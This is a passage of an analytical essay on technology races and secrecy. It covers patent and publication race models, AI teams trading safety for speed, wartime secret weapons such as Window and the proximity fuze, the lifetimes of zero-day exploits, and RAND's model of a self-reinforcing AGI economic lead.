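If the firms could see each other's progress, a firm that saw its rival about to patent would patent first. Knowing this, the rival would patent earlier still. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that the firms' standards for patenting would fall at once to about the level that secret rivals reach only after a long time. The expected race is therefore longer when progress is secret, but it still tends to end sooner than the firms would choose if they worked as a team and shared the proceeds. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove this for the whole race only if the quality of the winner's invention does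 not affect the loser's payoff, and otherwise only for the late stages.

They suggest that a growing threat of industrial espionage may help explain why American patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s. The timing fits, but patent law also became more favorable to patent holders in that period, and they present espionage as an additional explanation.

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) models two researchers who each have a breakthrough at a random time, keep it secret, and decide how long to work on it before publishing. The first to publish gains more the longer the idea has matured, and the other gets nothing. Neither knows whether the other has had a breakthrough yet.

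Bobtcheff and colleagues prove that the game has only one equilibrium if the researchers are alike. Its simplest case is easy to work out. Let R(m) be the value of being first with an idea that has matured for time m, and suppose that each researcher's breakthrough comes at a constant rate λ. A researcher should publish when

R′(m)/R(m) = λ

The left-hand side is the proportional rate at which further work raises the idea's value, and the right-hand side is the risk per unit of time that the rival publishes first. If an idea's value grows in proportion to the time spent on it, the researcher should publish after a time of 1/λ, which is also the average wait for a breakthrough.

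More frequent breakthroughs therefore lead researchers to publish less mature work. Better tools for developing ideas have the opposite effect if they raise the value of further work, so a technology that speeds up both discovery and development could make published work more or less mature. Bobtcheff and colleagues also find that if the researchers differ in ability, the more capable one lets ideas mature for longer. Because of secrecy, researchers still gain something by waiting, and competition does not eliminate the whole value of the prize, whereas it can in Fudenberg and Tirole's model.

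Charles Darwin is one of their examples. In 1856, a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace on the origin of new species left him torn between completing a full account of his theory and publishing a short one quickly. He chose the short one only in 1858, when a second parcel from Wallace showed that he was about to lose priority. Darwin's and Wallace's papers were read together that July.

A rival may also be holding back because it has found a problem. In Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti's *Negative Results in Science*, two players get separate evidence about the same risky project. If one is ready to invest and the other has not invested, the other may have received bad news. So when the other's evidence is likely to be private, each player waits for more evidence before investing. But this caution does not make investment profitable on average, because the fear of preemption still drives its expected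 value to zero. Similarly, when a developer sees no rival releasing a comparable model, its rivals may lack the capability, or they may have it and consider it dangerous.

### When rushing can cause a disaster

In the models so far, a firm that rushes loses money or publishes weaker work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which cutting corners can cause a disaster for everyone. Each of n teams has a capability drawn uniformly from 0 to μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

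A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures *enmity*. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, all choose the same safety level. Cutting safety slightly, by ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.
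- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk.
- If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With any more caution, the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake it by cutting corners.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

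| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk, and in these examples so does having fewer teams. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Knowing their own capability raises the risk, and knowing their rivals' as well usually raises it further. In the last row, however, where enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know only their own capability take more risk than teams that know everyone's.

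Total ignorance is not a realistic option for a developer that can already test its own model. Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was close to the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be or which methods would work. The last two columns are more relevant now, and in them the effect of information is smaller and can be positive or negative.

The percentages are also averages over many possible races. In the first row, the strongest team is at least one unit ahead a quarter of the time. When every team knows it has such a lead, the strongest team can take full safety precautions and still win. A leader becomes less careful when it learns that the race is close, but can be more careful when it learns that it is far ahead. A developer whose model is well ahead should therefore want to know the size of its lead, even though such knowledge raises the average risk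 in most of these cases.

These numbers depend on a very simple model, in which each unit of safety a team gives up adds the same amount of speed. In practice, some tests take almost no time, and a badly tested AI system can slow its developer down. The model also has only one prize and doesn't let the teams make deals.

### When there is less reason to rush

A company's rivals may be further behind than it fears, or it may have none. Suppose that in the first rush-or-test game, a company with no rival gets 7 by rushing and 10 by testing, the same 10 that two companies would share if both tested. Compared with testing, rushing gets the company 2 more if it has a rival, whatever the rival does, but 3 less if it has none. The company should therefore rush only if it thinks the chance that it has a rival is above 60%.

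In more elaborate models, doubt about a rival also reduces the pressure to act early. In Hendricks's model, as Hoppe describes it, firms that are unsure whether their rival can innovate adopt later than the firms in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, and keep some of the first-mover advantage. In *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, a player does not know whether its competitor has arrived, and this uncertainty also preserves some of the value that a race would otherwise destroy.

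The leader also has less reason to hurry if its rivals cannot overtake it. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, show that even a tiny head start can sometimes deter rivals from competing. This depends on whether a follower can jump ahead of the leader or has to catch up first.

Agreements can change the payoffs themselves. Suppose a rule in the first game takes 3 points from a company that rushes alone and gives them to the company that tested. Both then get 4, and testing is better whatever the rival does. A penalty of 3 on anyone who rushes also makes testing better whatever the rival does. These rules are more reliable than only cutting the lone rusher's payoff from 7 to 4, because that cut left a company that tested alone with 1 and so did not remove the fear of being second.

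Some scientific journals do something similar. According to Lab Manager's *How to Foster Innovation in Science*, PLOS and eLife offer "scoop protection", which lets researchers publish even if a rival has beaten them to a result. Scientists can also make their own arrangements instead of trying to beat each other. The Scientist's *Simultaneous Release* describes how Chris Burge and Ben Blencowe did this after they talked at an airport in 2012 and realised that their laboratories were both close to publishing on the same question.

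Burge and Blencowe had known each other for years and had little reason to suspect a trick. Companies and states will usually need a way to check that the other side is keeping its word, which is a central difficulty for proposals to slow AI development. Their case also complicates the argument for secrecy. They could make a deal only because each told the other how far he had got, and in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model that disclosure would have sped up the race. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Sharing information about progress is therefore safer if the two sides can make a deal at the same time.

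Most real contests have more than one prize, and the first to act does not always win the largest. Hoppe cites research by Golder and Tellis on 50 markets, which found that later entrants did better on average and that almost half of the pioneers failed. Earlier studies had overstated pioneers' success because they left out those that failed. If a new technology is unlikely to work, each firm may prefer to let another try it first, and in Hoppe's own model the contest then becomes a waiting game instead of a race. In *Quick or Persistent?* (2015), the same two firms may try to outwait each other under some market conditions and race under others.

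Rivals can still compete away their gains when they have several opportunities to invest. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* describes two firms that invest repeatedly in a growing market and keep some of their gains under a broad range of realistic conditions. But Riordan and Salant (1994) find that if the firms compete fiercely on price, one firm makes every adoption and its discounted profits are zero.

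Repetition can also make patience worthwhile. Suppose the two companies play the first rush-or-test game every year, and each tests until the other rushes, then rushes every year afterward. A company that rushes gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year. If it values next year's payoff at w times this year's, it should keep testing as long as w is at least one half. A company that expects the next model to decide the whole contest puts almost no value on later rounds, so the threat of future rushing will not deter it.

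## Capabilities that are given away by using them

Rivals in a race hurry because of what they expect the holder of a capability to do, but they can also learn from what it does. The first use of a weapon shows the enemy that it works and may leave behind a sample for the enemy to take apart. If rivals depend on such lessons to catch up, premise 2 fails, because they will not soon match a capability that stays hidden.

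Commanders in both world wars had to guess how much the enemy would learn from a first use.

### Window and the proximity fuze

Britain had a way to blind German radar, called Window, more than a year before using it. Window consisted of metal strips cut to about half the wavelength of the enemy's radar. A bundle dropped from an aircraft gave an echo like a bomber's, and enough bundles hid the real bombers among false echoes. Joan Curran, a physicist at Britain's radar research establishment, tested the strips in early 1942 and found that they worked.

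The Royal Air Force (RAF) came close to using the strips, known as Window, that spring. But they would work just as well against British radar, and the head of Fighter Command objected. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, also urged delay. Both men feared that the Luftwaffe would see Window once, copy it and come back to bomb British cities.

Germany had already invented the same strips and tested them in 1942 under the name Düppel. Hermann Göring restricted the work because he feared that the British would get the idea. Each air force was protecting a secret that the other already had. Göring's restrictions also held back German work on defences against the strips.

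By June 1943 most of Germany's bombers were busy in Russia and the Mediterranean, and the RAF was losing nearly 5% of the aircraft it sent on each major raid on the Ruhr. Churchill approved Window that month, and Bomber Command first dropped it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July, after the Allies had landed in Sicily. Bomber Command lost 12 of 791 aircraft that night, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% on earlier raids on the city.

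The advantage Bomber Command gained by dropping foil strips to jam German radar faded within months. The Luftwaffe sent fighters to find the bombers by eye over the burning cities, and then brought in an airborne radar with a longer wavelength that the strips did not match. In March 1944 Bomber Command lost 95 of 795 aircraft in a raid on Nuremberg.

Historians still argue about how much harm the delay did. In the Ruhr campaign of spring and early summer 1943, Bomber Command lost about 870 aircraft in some 18,500 sorties. At the 2.8% loss rate of the four big Hamburg raids, it would have lost about 350 fewer. That estimate is probably too high, because German defences would have adapted in the spring much as they did in the autumn. The case for waiting was stronger in 1942, when German bombers were still raiding English cities, than in the spring of 1943.

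The Allies had a lead in proximity fuzes and restricted their use to protect it. The fuze was a tiny radio set in the nose of a shell that detonated the shell near its target, so gunners no longer had to guess the right moment. The American cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese aircraft with it in January 1943. For almost two more years, the Allies used it only where unexploded shells would fall into the sea or onto friendly ground, as in the defence of England against flying bombs. If Germany had recovered a dud, it might have copied the fuze to use against Allied bombers, or learned how to jam it.

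In October 1944 the Allied chiefs of staff agreed to let armies use the fuze on land from the end of the year. The German attack in the Ardennes on 16 December brought the date forward. Germany surrendered less than five months later without having fielded a copy.

The Soviet Union got the fuze through espionage rather than from its use. In the same month that armies began firing it, Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer spying for the Soviets, gave his contact a complete one. A spy can shorten a lead even if the holder never uses the capability.

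The restriction on the fuze was cleverer than holding it back entirely, because it allowed every use that left no sample behind. A company selling access to an AI model has a harder problem, because the model's answers are themselves samples. A follower can train its own model on them, a practice called *distillation*.

### Gas and tanks

Critics usually say that the armies used gas at Ypres and tanks on the Somme too soon and on too small a scale.

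On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres released about 150 tons of chlorine from cylinders. The French and Algerian soldiers opposite died or fled, leaving a gap several miles wide. The German command had treated the attack as a trial and kept few reserves ready, so its infantry advanced about two miles and dug in. Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the work, is said to have complained that Germany would have won the war if it had launched a large attack instead of an experiment.

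Germany could have made better use of the surprise of its gas attack, but it probably could not have waited much longer. The gas needed the right wind, which the troops had already waited weeks for, and Germany was moving divisions to the eastern front. The secret was also unlikely to last. About a week before the attack, a German deserter described the cylinders to the French, who did little about it.

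Ernest Swinton, one of the British officers behind the tank, warned in February 1916 against using tanks in small numbers as they came out of the factory. Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, wanted them for the Somme anyway. On 15 September he had 49, of which about 32 reached their starting points. They helped take the village of Flers, but there was no breakthrough. David Lloyd George complained in his memoirs that the army had given away a great secret for one ruined hamlet.

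Germany made little use of what it learned from Britain's first tank attack, on the Somme in September 1916. It gave tanks a low priority and built only about 20 of its own design. When the British attacked at Cambrai with more than 400 tanks in November 1917, they still achieved surprise, although within weeks they lost most of the ground they had taken. The tanks' poor performance in 1916 may have helped the British by persuading German commanders that they had little to fear.

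Haig's defenders add that the army had to learn how to use tanks. The early ones broke down constantly, and a mass attack by crews who had never fought in them could have failed completely. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes the same point about secret weapons in general, which may disappoint in battle if their users never practise with them under realistic conditions. Secrecy preserves surprise, but it weakens the capability somewhat by limiting that practice.

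| | First use | Enemy's countermeasure | Enemy's own version in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chlorine gas | April 1915 | Improvised masks within days | After 5 months |
| Tanks | September 1916 | Armour-piercing bullets and forward field guns, over the following months | After 18 months |
| Window | July 1943 | New tactics within weeks, new radar within months | After about 2½ months |
| Proximity fuze on land | December 1944 | None before the surrender | None before the surrender |

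In the three cases where the enemy had time to respond, countermeasures came first, although the main worry in the debates over Window and the fuze had been imitation. With Window, countermeasures did far more damage than the German copy. The Luftwaffe first dropped its own strips over England in October 1943, but it had too few bombers in the west for them to matter much. A holder deciding whether to use a capability should therefore consider how easily the enemy could defend against it, as well as how soon the enemy could build its own.

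The fuze also shows why timing within a conflict matters. Giving a capability away does little harm if the conflict will be over before the enemy can respond. The Allies could expect that with the fuze in December 1944, but not with Window in 1942.

### Secret weapons cannot deter

Window was meant for a war that Britain was already fighting. In peacetime, a state may want a capability mainly to deter an attack, which works only if its rival knows about the capability. Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet told the Americans.

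Green and Long study *clandestine capabilities*, which, unlike the film's machine, may stop working once the enemy learns of them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because it feared that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter or find some other countermeasure. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who did respond, and the United States needed years to recover part of its lost tracking ability.

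A state could announce that it has such a capability and keep the details secret, but a rival may not believe it. A demonstration is more convincing but reveals more about the capability.

According to Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, most earlier scholars thought that states had few reasons to reveal clandestine capabilities. They think a long peacetime rivalry gives a state more reason to do so, depending on two things: how unique the capability is and how well the rival is likely to respond. A simple inequality shows how the two fit together. Let D be the political gain from revealing the capability, W its worth in a war, R the worth of the best substitute, and q the chance that revealing it leads the rival to a countermeasure. The state should reveal it if

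D > q(W − R)

Uniqueness is the gap between W and R, and responsiveness is q. Suppose a capability is worth 100 in a war. If it has no substitute and the rival has an 80% chance of countering it once revealed, the expected loss from revealing it is 80. If a substitute worth 70 exists and the chance of a counter is only 20%, the expected loss is 6, and even a modest political gain would justify revealing the capability.

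Green and Long give a Cold War example close to each extreme. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, an American programme called CANOPY WING was meant to interfere with Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily, so the United States had strong reason to keep it secret. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted the Soviet air defence force's radio messages, which let it show that Moscow was lying about the airliner. The United States had other ways of listening, and changing the communications system would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

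The main evidence in *Conceal or Reveal?* is an extended case study of American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines, and it fits the paper's predictions. The case covers only one contest between two states, and the records of secret programmes are incomplete. But the theory explains why the same government would reveal some secrets and guard others, which a general rule in favour of secrecy cannot.

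A state can sometimes show what a capability does without showing how it does it. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were real, while apparently feeding it false technical information. In 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes recommends using this approach more widely. For example, a state could prove that a missile can hit ships at a certain range while hiding the data that would help an enemy stop it.

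Revealing part of a capability can also mislead a rival about what to defend against. Mahnken suggests in *Selective Disclosure* that partial information may provoke a competitor into spending heavily on countermeasures against a capability it only half understands. Some of the rival's effort to catch up is then wasted, a benefit that neither silence nor full disclosure provides.

### How long a secret software flaw lasts

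There are too few comparable cases of military secrets to calculate the rate at which rivals catch up. The rate is easier to measure for software flaws, because researchers can often establish when one person found a flaw and when someone else made it public.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines more than 200 exploits that a private research group, called BUSBY in the report, collected between 2002 and 2016. The flaws they exploited had no public fix when the group found them. An exploit and its underlying flaw lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery, with a confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. About a quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

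The researchers looked for features that predicted how long an exploit lasted, such as the operating system or whether the source code was public, but none was statistically significant. With so few deaths in the sample, they could easily have missed a real predictor. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, so a buyer should not count on the longer figure.

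An exploit seems to last much less time once somebody attacks with it. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days for attacks that use such exploits, about an eighth of the average life in the BUSBY collection. The comparison is imperfect because the two figures come from different flaws, the 312-day average covers only attacks that somebody eventually noticed, and some of BUSBY's exploits may have been in use too. Even so, a gap this large is good evidence that use shortens an exploit's life.

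The difference matters most to a holder saving an exploit for a rare occasion. If the exploit expires at a steady rate and the occasions arrive at a steady rate, the chance that it still works when the next occasion comes is

average life / (average life + average wait)

Suppose an occasion worth sacrificing an exploit for comes once every five years on average. An exploit with a life of 6.9 years has a 58% chance of still working when that occasion arrives, compared with 15% for one with a life of 312 days. Routine spying with the exploit would therefore have to be quite valuable to justify using it in the meantime.

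This may seem to conflict with the common view that cyber weapons lose their value over time even if they are not used. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that they differ from other weapons in both degree and kind because their ability to cause harm is so temporary. How long it lasts depends on the flaw, how the attacker gets access, the damaging code, and who is attacking and defending.

The two views are compatible if a weapon needs more than a flaw to work. Suppose the flaw lasts 6.9 years on average, but the attacker's access to a particular network lasts only one. If losing either disables the weapon, it will last about ten and a half months on average. A state with enough staff and money can replace the missing part, so Smeets thinks the short life of these weapons favours great powers.

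### Why the estimates disagree

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that other people would find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, think this is too low. They examined 2,679 serious flaws reported in four widely used software products and counted how many had been reported by at least two independent parties:

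| Software | Flaws in the sample | Share found more than once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android operating system | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is unreliable. OpenSSL's most famous flaw, Heartbleed, had been in the code for years when two teams found it within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one of them.

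Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Ablon and Bogart studied exploits that a private group had kept for use, and checked when outsiders disclosed the flaws. Herr and colleagues looked at whether flaws reported to the software's maker were also reported by someone else. People who report flaws often use similar automated tools and look in similar places, so they may find the same flaw more often than a public bug hunter and a secret one would.

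The observation periods differ too. Once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could usually count only duplicates that arrived before the fix. More than 60% of the duplicates in Chrome and Android came within a month. Some finders may have been following the same public clue, which would make the rate overstate independent discovery. But the short period also leaves out anyone who would have found the flaw later, which would make the rate too low.

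The 5.7% figure is also lower than an average life of 6.9 years would imply. If exploits expire at a constant rate, that average means about 13.5% should expire each year, more than twice as many and well within the range that Herr and colleagues report. The two numbers in Ablon and Bogart come from different calculations. The average life comes from a statistical model of 127 exploits with usable dates. The 5.7% is the median of the yearly rates for a larger set, and a median gives little weight to a few years with unusually high rates. This effect is stronger for 90-day rates, because many of those short periods had few or no disclosures. The 5.7% therefore describes a typical year reasonably well, but a holder planning for several years should probably assume a higher rate.

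Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, disputed the average life in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, putting it closer to one year, with a maximum of three. He said that patching and disclosure had become much more common over the previous five years or so. If so, an average going back to 2002 would be out of date. He based his estimate on experience rather than a published sample.

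None of these figures measures how often an adversary secretly finds a flaw that a spy agency already holds, which is what the agency most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government stockpiles worry about this kind of rediscovery, but the BUSBY data can show only how often flaws become public. If an adversary has found the flaw and said nothing, the agency has lost the flaw's exclusive value without knowing it. The agency's own citizens are also exposed, since they use the same software.

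American agencies weigh this risk when they decide whether to keep a flaw or tell the software's maker about it. An agency that keeps 100 flaws should expect outsiders to disclose about six of them in a year at the 5.7% rate, or about 13 at the 12.7% rate. At either rate, it could justify keeping a flaw for an important and imminent operation, but would find it hard to justify keeping one indefinitely with no purpose in mind.

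Agencies can also lose their secrets all at once. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools taken from the NSA, and one of the leaked flaws made the WannaCry worm possible. Herr and colleagues note that one of five serious flaws in the leak had already been used by attackers and then patched. They warn against treating that as a 20% rediscovery rate, because nobody outside the agency knows what other flaws it held.

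### What AI may do to these lifetimes

The BUSBY data end in March 2016 and the data in *Taking Stock* end in 2017, before AI systems could find serious flaws with little human help. Neither dataset can therefore show whether such systems have shortened the life of a secret flaw. Repeating the BUSBY study with exploits found in the last few years would be a useful way to measure this. Counting the flaws that AI has found would not be enough, because many of them may never have been held in secret by anyone.

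There are good reasons to expect AI to shorten the time that software flaws stay secret. Ablon and Bogart found little overlap between the flaws known to private researchers and those found by public bug hunters, and one explanation they give is that the two groups work differently. Bug hunters often use *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program junk data until it breaks, while private researchers may read the code by hand and find different flaws. An AI system that can read code as a skilled researcher does would let bug hunters search the same places. They also note that overlap could be high even for deeply buried flaws if everyone uses the same techniques, which seems likely if everyone uses one of a few AI models.

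Fuzzing offers a precedent. Google runs an automated fuzzing system on Chrome, and Herr and colleagues count a flaw as rediscovered when both this system and an outsider find it. They reason that attackers can use a widely available tool just as defenders can.

In July 2025, Google reported a more relevant case. Its AI agent, Big Sleep, found a flaw in the database software SQLite that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. Google had clues from its own intelligence on those attackers, so the discovery was not fully independent. But the attackers still lost their secret before they could use it, as premise 2 predicts.

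If AI helped outsiders find secret flaws five times as fast, the average life of an exploit would fall from 6.9 years to about 1.4. A holder who waited three months would then lose about 17% of the exploit's exclusive value instead of 4%, ignoring discounting. This would strengthen the case for using exploits sooner or disclosing the flaws so they can be fixed.

How far it moves depends on how many flaws there are, which is an old dispute. Ablon and Bogart describe Schneier as believing that flaws are plentiful, and the security researcher Dan Geer as believing that they are scarce enough for the American government to buy up the market. If Geer is right, faster searching will mean many more collisions, and defenders could eventually fix most flaws. If Schneier is right, two searchers can each find many flaws with little overlap, and secret flaws may last longer than the calculation suggests.

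AI should also make a lost exploit easier to replace. BUSBY's researchers already took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and finding the flaw usually took longer. If AI shortens both steps, each exploit may not last as long, but it may also matter less to its owner. In Green and Long's terms, it would be less unique, so the owner would have less to lose by using it.

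## Whether using a lead makes it last

An exploit usually loses value once its owner attacks with it, but a product can gain value from use, because customers fund the next version and show the maker what needs fixing. Premise 4 depends on gains like the product's outlasting the lead.

### What use builds and what it gives away

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviews the research on pioneering firms and describes three main ways an early start can give a firm an advantage that lasts for years. A firm that produces first can learn to produce more cheaply, and may patent what it learns. It can take the best sites and suppliers before anyone else wants them. Its customers may also face *switching costs*, the money and effort needed to change to another product.

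In *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, Muhaj and Kennedy (2026) expect that once governments and developers have built their own systems around one supplier's models, switching will be harder and that supplier's technical standards will tend to spread. But they think the lasting position could go to a follower that sells an adequate model cheaply, rather than to the supplier with the best model, because most customers can manage with an adequate one.

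Going first also has disadvantages, and Lieberman and Montgomery list four. Followers can copy the pioneer for less than it spent. A new technology may overtake its product, or customers may come to want something else. The pioneer may also be slow to respond because it has invested so much in the old product. Cahill (1996) adds in *Pioneer advantage* that a new product often goes through a "long useless stage". A follower can watch the pioneer struggle through it, spend much less on research and enter when the market begins to grow.

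Several of the benefits depend on how widely a developer deploys a capability. Revenue and switching costs come only from selling it. A developer that keeps a model for internal use forgoes both but can still use the model to help build the next one.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

A lead grows or shrinks depending on which of these effects is stronger. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models the contest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a human can. A country has a decisive economic advantage when ordinary economic feedback keeps widening its lead until its rival can't catch up through any policy it could afford.

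The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- x, the gap in the quality of their technology
- z, the gap in deployment, or how much of the economy's work AI does
- h, the gap in hardware, such as chips and data centres

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means that the two are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. Once the initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

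change in x = ax + β × min(z, h)

change in z = ρx + bz − τ × max(z − h, 0)

change in h = μy + ch

The constants a, b and c (written as λ with subscripts in Sytsma) set how fast each gap would grow or shrink if left alone. A negative value means that the gap closes as the follower copies and invests. At a = −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves about every five years. Sytsma always makes b and c negative but lets a be positive, which would mean that better AI helps the leader build still better AI (the *intelligence explosion*).

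The other constants link the gaps. The leader learns from running its AI at scale (β), and better technology leads to more deployment (ρ). The leader also invests some of its extra income, y, in hardware (μ). If deployment runs ahead of hardware, the shortage limits deployment (τ), and the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run.

The income gap is

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

where k is the gap in ordinary capital per person, such as buildings and machines. If capital adjusts quickly, k grows to match x + z, and the income gap is then simply x + z. If capital adjusts slowly, income follows with a delay.

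Suppose that hardware is plentiful and a is negative, so the technology gap would close on its own. The lead still grows if

βρ > ab

The left-hand side is the strength of the loop in which deployment improves the technology and better technology leads to more deployment. The right-hand side measures how fast the two gaps close by themselves. Sytsma calls this loop the *development flywheel*, and two of the report's illustrative cases fall on opposite sides of the line:

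| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a and b | −0.25 each | −0.20 each |
| β and ρ | 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.90 each |
| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| ab | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| The lead | Shrinks | Grows |

The flywheel soon runs short of hardware. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead then grows only if

βμ > a(c + μ)

so the outcome depends on how much of its extra income the leader reinvests. With the flywheel's other values and c at −0.20, μ has to be above about 0.036. On Sytsma's scale, that corresponds to spending about 3.6% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. World spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was running at about 0.4% of world GDP.

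Even a leader that spends 10% of GDP gains much more slowly once hardware is short. In the flywheel case, the equations imply that the gaps double about once a year while hardware is plentiful and about every four and a half years once it is short. Sytsma calls this second loop a hardware moat, because the follower needs the same hardware and has less income to buy it.

### What the simulations found

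Nobody has measured β or ρ for an AI that can replace human workers, so Sytsma drew most of the constants at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs cover head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with fast and slow capital adjustment, and each simulates 20 years.

| Head start | Lead shrinks (fast / slow capital) | Income gap reaches 100-fold (fast / slow capital) |
| --- | --- | --- |
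| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

Overall, the gap widened in about 79% of runs, and the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's in 51%. A longer head start made an extreme gap more likely but had almost no effect on whether the lead grew or shrank. In the runs where the gap widened but never reached a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

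These shares reflect the ranges used for the constants more than the likely future. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five runs out of eight. A positive *a* always makes the lead grow within the ranges for the other constants, so the range for *a* guaranteed that more than 60% of runs would diverge.

A hundredfold gap was much more common when a was positive. About 78% of those runs reached one (1,942 of roughly 2,500), compared with about 5% of the runs in which a was negative (82 of roughly 1,500). Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of those 82 runs, and the development flywheel drove the other two. Someone who accepts the other ranges but gives an intelligence explosion only a 10% chance should therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time, rather than the 51% found across all runs.

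The upper limit for a comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma takes an estimate that AI software doubles in effectiveness every six months, and supposes that automated research would make progress four times as fast. Sytsma also assumes that half of that progress counts towards technology quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others copy it. Multiplying these together gives about 0.5 a year.

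That calculation describes a leader with a fixed speed advantage, which would widen the technology gap by the same amount every year. In the model, the gap grows in proportion to its own size, so the leader gets faster as it gets further ahead. Evidence that automation would give research a one-time speedup does not establish this stronger claim.

### If the follower fights back

Sytsma also took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. In *full-stack denial*, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows its technology as well as its hardware. In *ecosystem containment*, it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years:

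| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial, intelligence explosion | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Denial, no explosion | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, intelligence explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, no explosion | 10% | 15% | 19% |

If the follower starts strong denial earlier, while the gap is still small, it prevents the extreme outcome in about 25% of the explosion runs instead of 12%. Sytsma concludes that a follower's timing may matter more than how forcefully it acts.

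That is less clear when there is no explosion. Strong denial then works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial. The policies also do poorly against an explosion largely because they are small. Strong denial lowers a by only 0.06, in a model where a can be as high as 0.50, so the technology gap usually remains self-reinforcing.

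A leader that relies on deployment and reinvestment has to win customers and build data centres, and its rivals can see it doing both. Sytsma's short summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 14.5 years to reach a hundredfold gap by this route, compared with 10 years through an intelligence explosion. Rivals would have years to respond, and judging by the model, a forceful response would often work.

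### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. One unit of AI labour does the work of 1 to 16 people, and output is never limited by tasks that only humans can do. If some work still needs people, extra AI adds less to output, and the loops that run through deployment get weaker. An appendix to the report works through this case and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible. But because the simulations assume perfect substitution, they are poor evidence about what a company gains from a few months' lead with AI that replaces only some of what workers do.

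The model also holds its parameters fixed. Sytsma notes that if the follower copied harder as it fell further behind, a gap that grows without limit in the model could instead settle at a very large but finite size. The model also leaves out allies, third countries, and trade in AI products.

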